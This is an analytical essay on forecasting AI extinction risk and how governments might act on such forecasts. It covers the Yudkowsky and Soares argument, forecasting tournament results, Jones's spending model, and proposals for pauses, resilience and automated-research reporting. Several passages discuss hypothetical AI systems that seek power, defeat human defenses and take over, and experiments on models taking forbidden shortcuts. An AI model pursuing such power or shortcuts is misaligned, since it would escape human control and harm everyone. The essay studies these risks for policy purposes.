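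In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, everyone will die, and that this outcome is easier to predict than the events leading up to it. By analogy, an amateur chess player can safely predict losing to the best chess program but can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does.

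In the bottom right corner of the table, catastrophe is almost certain even though no single route to it is likely. So a critic does not refute the argument by finding that each proposed story of how AI would kill everyone is improbable.

But the prediction that the chess program will beat the amateur assumes that the program is far stronger, that it plays to win, and that the amateur can't change the rules or switch it off. Thousands of earlier games also support the prediction. The corresponding prediction about AI has no such record behind it, and it assumes that AI's advantage would be large enough to defeat any human defense, that its aims would leave no room for people, and that nobody would stop it before it had that advantage.

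The premise about ability depends partly on takeoff. An AI only somewhat better than its rivals might lose, or might prefer a bargain to a fight, and then the details of the path matter again. The premise about aims is more disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow an AI through training and cannot choose what it ends up wanting, and that very few of the goals it might acquire would be best served by keeping people alive. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* disputes the mathematical support for expecting such an AI to seek power. In experiments, some models almost never take forbidden shortcuts, which shows that training can shape behavior, but those models had no chance of defeating humanity.

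The claim depends on q being close to one, which makes it a claim about magnitude, but it doesn't depend on a date, a takeoff speed or a particular route. Someone who accepts everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about the number of routes, but gives the shared conditions a 50 percent probability, should put the probability of catastrophe at no more than 50 percent. That would still justify extreme precautions, but it differs from the conclusion in the book's title.

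### How far forecasters disagree

The most thorough attempt to collect such probabilities was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together experts on various threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants tried to persuade one another and earned money if they succeeded, but few changed their minds. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

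| Group | Lowest quarter, up to | Median | Highest quarter, from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | nearly 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025; superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across four AI questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

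On all the short-term questions together, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both groups were also too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Forecasters' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. The tournament's designers had hoped that short-term results would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but so far those results have been little help.

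The AI results are good evidence that superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress, but this explains only part of the gap between their extinction estimates and the experts'. In Carlsmith's chain, speed mainly affects the first premise. If a superforecaster had given that premise 50 percent and now considered it certain, their estimate of extinction would double, from 0.38 to 0.76 percent. To reach the experts' 3 percent this way, they would need to have given the premise only about 13 percent at first. The rest of the gap probably comes from disagreement over whether people can control advanced AI, which results from mathematics competitions can't resolve.

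More questions will be decided in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent. The result will again test views about progress more than views about danger.

### Uncertainty about the estimates themselves

When experts disagree this much, a single number that combines their answers depends on the method used. If five experts give 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 30 percent, the median is 1 percent and the average is 7.3 percent. The 30 percent answer accounts for most of the average, but the median would be the same if that answer were 10 percent or 90 percent.

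*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* shows how widely experts disagree about the risk. It replaces Carlsmith's figures with those of AI safety researchers who reviewed his report, which gives a median of 9.15 percent. It then fits a curve to the spread of their estimates. On this curve, about 10 percent of experts put the risk above 17 percent, and about 5 percent above 27 percent. The MTAIR members call this spread "meta-uncertainty" and doubt that anyone could defend a decision based on a single probability that combines such different opinions.

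Such a spread can make research more valuable even when the spread doesn't change the decision. Suppose a government could pay $5 billion for a precaution that would prevent a $100 billion disaster. If the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 19 percent, the average is 10 percent and the expected loss without the precaution is $10 billion, so the government should buy it, just as it should if everyone agreed on 10 percent. But if a study first showed which figure was right, the government would skip the precaution at 1 percent, with an expected loss of $1 billion, and pay the $5 billion at 19 percent. Its average cost would fall from $5 billion to $3 billion, so the study would be worth up to $2 billion.

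This way of representing uncertainty has two weaknesses. The curve describes only the views of the people chosen to respond, and most superforecasters would be far below its median. The reviewers also had to answer in terms of Carlsmith's six premises, and a few declined to give some figures because they were reluctant to accept his division of the problem. If this division is wrong, the curve could be wrong in a way its width doesn't reflect.

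### The case against using the numbers in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on these estimates at all. They don't object to them in academic work or private decisions, but they see only three ways to justify a probability to the people whose freedom a policy restricts:

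- from the frequency of similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents
- from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do with asteroids, whose size and frequency follow a known pattern
- from the forecaster's judgment, backed by a good record

They find that none of these works for extinction by AI. It resembles no past event, nobody has a theory of it comparable to the physics that predicts asteroid impacts, and success in forecasting elections isn't evidence that someone can forecast human extinction.

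Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster could exaggerate small risks without anyone noticing. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one who reports it exactly and one who never gives a figure below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be fairly sure of telling the two apart with a standard scoring rule. That number is so large because very few of the questions concern rare events. Suppose instead that the second forecaster gave 1 percent to each of 300 independent, one-in-a-million disasters. If those forecasts were right, we would expect three of the disasters to happen, and there would be only a 5 percent chance of none happening. If none did, people would have good reason to doubt the forecasts. Exaggeration is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan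 and Kapoor suggest, though a good record on other disasters might still not carry over to AI.

They suspect that scoring rules also push estimates up, because these rules heavily penalize giving a very low probability to something that then happens. But a forecaster who gives equal weight to one in a million and 1 percent gets the best expected score by answering 0.5 percent, which is close to the top of the range but is also the correct average of the forecaster's beliefs. Their concern about selection is harder to answer. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to study it, and Carlsmith acknowledges that most of the people he discusses it with are unusually worried about it.

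The best reply is that a government can't avoid acting on some probability. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a $1 trillion disaster, declining to pay makes sense only if the chance of disaster is below 0.1 percent or the government has a better use for the money. Carlsmith similarly notes that our actions often amount to bets about the future even if we make no forecast. Ministers who say the probability is unknown and do nothing are still making such a bet, but they haven't explained it.

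This reply doesn't make any particular estimate more reliable, but it does change what a government has to explain. The government can publish the break-even probability and say why it thinks the risk is above or below it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection remains strong when a policy is burdensome and only a high estimate would justify it, or when the burdens fall mainly on people who reject that estimate. Their example is restrictions on openly released AI models.

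### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tests whether a break-even calculation can work for extinction. He starts from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at about $10 million. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. At the same rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 the economy produces per person in a year. Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output during COVID, when the risk of death was around 0.3 percent, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

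People can't spend more than they have, and money may not buy much safety, so Jones's model adds both limits. His condition for spending anything at all comes down to what the first dollar buys:

value of safety from the first dollar = T × ln(1 ÷ (1 − ξ)) × φ × δ × V

- T is the number of years until the danger arrives, 10 in his baseline.
- δ is the chance of extinction if nobody spends anything, 1 percent.
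- φ is the share of that risk that money could ever remove, one half.
- ξ is the share of the removable risk that a whole year's GDP would remove, also one half.
- V is the value of a person's remaining life after the danger has passed, about 122 years of today's consumption.

With these figures, the first dollar buys 10 × 0.69 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122, or about $4.20 worth of safety. Each further dollar buys less and requires people to give up consumption they value more. In Jones's baseline, which counts only people alive today, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Counting an equal number of future people as well raises the figure to 29.5 percent.

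The next table gives the values at which spending stops being worthwhile, if only one input changes.

| Input | Jones's baseline | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction without spending (δ) | 1% | 0.24% |
| Share of the risk that money could remove (φ) | 50% | 12% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (ξ) | 50% | 15% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $2.4 million |

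The recommendation changes quickly near these values. The best amount to spend is zero below a risk of 0.24 percent, 1 percent of GDP at a risk of 0.26 percent, and 8.3 percent of GDP at a risk of 0.5 percent. Changes to several inputs can also defeat the argument together even when no single change would. If we halve the first three inputs, to 0.5, 25 and 25 percent, the first dollar spent buys only 44 cents' worth of safety.

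Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk evenly from 0 to 2 percent and the other inputs from similarly wide ranges. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP was best in 65 percent of them, and spending nothing was best in 33 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. When he allowed risks of up to 10 percent, spending at least 1 percent was best in 87 percent of the runs.

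These shares depend on how he drew the inputs. The risk is below 0.24 percent in only 12 percent of draws if it is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2 percent, but in 60 percent of draws if it is drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 2 percent. A logarithmic scale may be more natural for a quantity on which experts differ by factors of a hundred.

The tournament's estimates fall on both sides of the break-even value. If the AI experts' median risk of 3 percent is spread evenly up to 2100, it comes to about 0.4 percent per decade, and the recommended spending under Jones's formula is about 5 percent of GDP. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent, spread the same way, comes to 0.05 percent per decade, and the recommended spending is zero. But if all of the superforecasters' risk falls in the next ten years, the recommended spending is again about 5 percent. Even a model that needs only a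 rough estimate of the risk's size may therefore also need a rough estimate of its timing.

Nobody has measured φ or ξ for AI, and it is unclear how even much smaller sums would affect the risk. The model also assumes that spending never makes things worse. As the race models show, safer technology can encourage developers to move faster, and if they speed up enough, even the first dollar of spending increases the risk. The case for spending is strongest for work that helps under all these models, such as research into how much spending can reduce the risk. A small research program can also start at once and grow if it succeeds, so the case for it doesn't depend on whether 1 percent of GDP is the right target.

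### Policies that need a date and policies that don't

Governments can adjust spending every year, but other policies have to be ready before a particular event or are hard to reverse. Some of the main proposals depend on forecasts much more than others.

| Policy | How much it depends on a date | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on automated AI research | Little | Warning signs that appear early enough to act on |
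| Resilience to AI-related harm | Little, if the work starts early | Harms that society can survive and contain |
| Tools that would make a pause possible | Somewhat, since they take time to build | Governments willing to use them |
| A pause as soon as possible | Heavily | Rivals that also pause, or can't catch up |

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report on their automated research to officials and independent auditors. The reports could cover how much of the research AI does, how quickly algorithms improve, and how companies divide their budgets among staff, experiments and automated researchers. Economists lack these data when they estimate r. Such reports are more valuable the less we know about takeoff, and they would be useful whether full automation is one year away or ten.

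Chan and colleagues also want governments to prepare stronger measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. This removes the need to forecast a date, but somebody still has to choose the threshold for action, and experts may disagree about whether AI has reached it, as METR and Anthropic did. But the threshold is based on something people can measure now, and they can correct it as measurements improve. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except one it favors.

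Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for making resilience, which they call the most neglected defense against AI risks, central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* similarly favors measures that don't require governments to restrict what companies release.

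Better medical countermeasures, for example, would help against natural outbreaks and against an engineered virus, whether it came from a terrorist, an AI or an accident, so they would be useful at almost any probability of an AI catastrophe. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what a superintelligent AI could do, even a society that recovers well from ordinary disasters would lose to one. Some of these defenses also take years to build, so they could come too late even though the case for them doesn't depend on knowing exactly when a catastrophe would happen.

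The AI Futures Project's call for a pause depends much more on when a superhuman AI researcher arrives. Lifland and colleagues wrote that if one was coming in 2027, as they then expected, it was incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI. They said companies were not on track to align such a system and that China could probably steal the method for training it. If it is instead ten years away, an immediate pause would delay AI's benefits and might end before the danger arrived.

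The argument also depends on how long it takes to make AI safe. If that takes six more years and dangerous AI would arrive in one, developers need to slow down by five years. If dangerous AI would arrive in ten, they don't need to slow down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. If so, some slowdown would be necessary even if the 2027 forecast were several years too early. The forecast mainly affects whether the slowdown has to start now. But nobody has measured how long the safety work will take either.

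Even whether a pause would raise or lower the risk depends on what others do. A pause could increase the risk if only one country observed it and a less careful rival took the lead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland wants to pause and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and kept racing, he would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing to China.

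*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up progress. It asks the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow that progress deliberately. These tools would give governments the option of a pause without committing them to one, so people with very different forecasts can support the request. But if the tools take two years to build and the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, they will not be ready in time.
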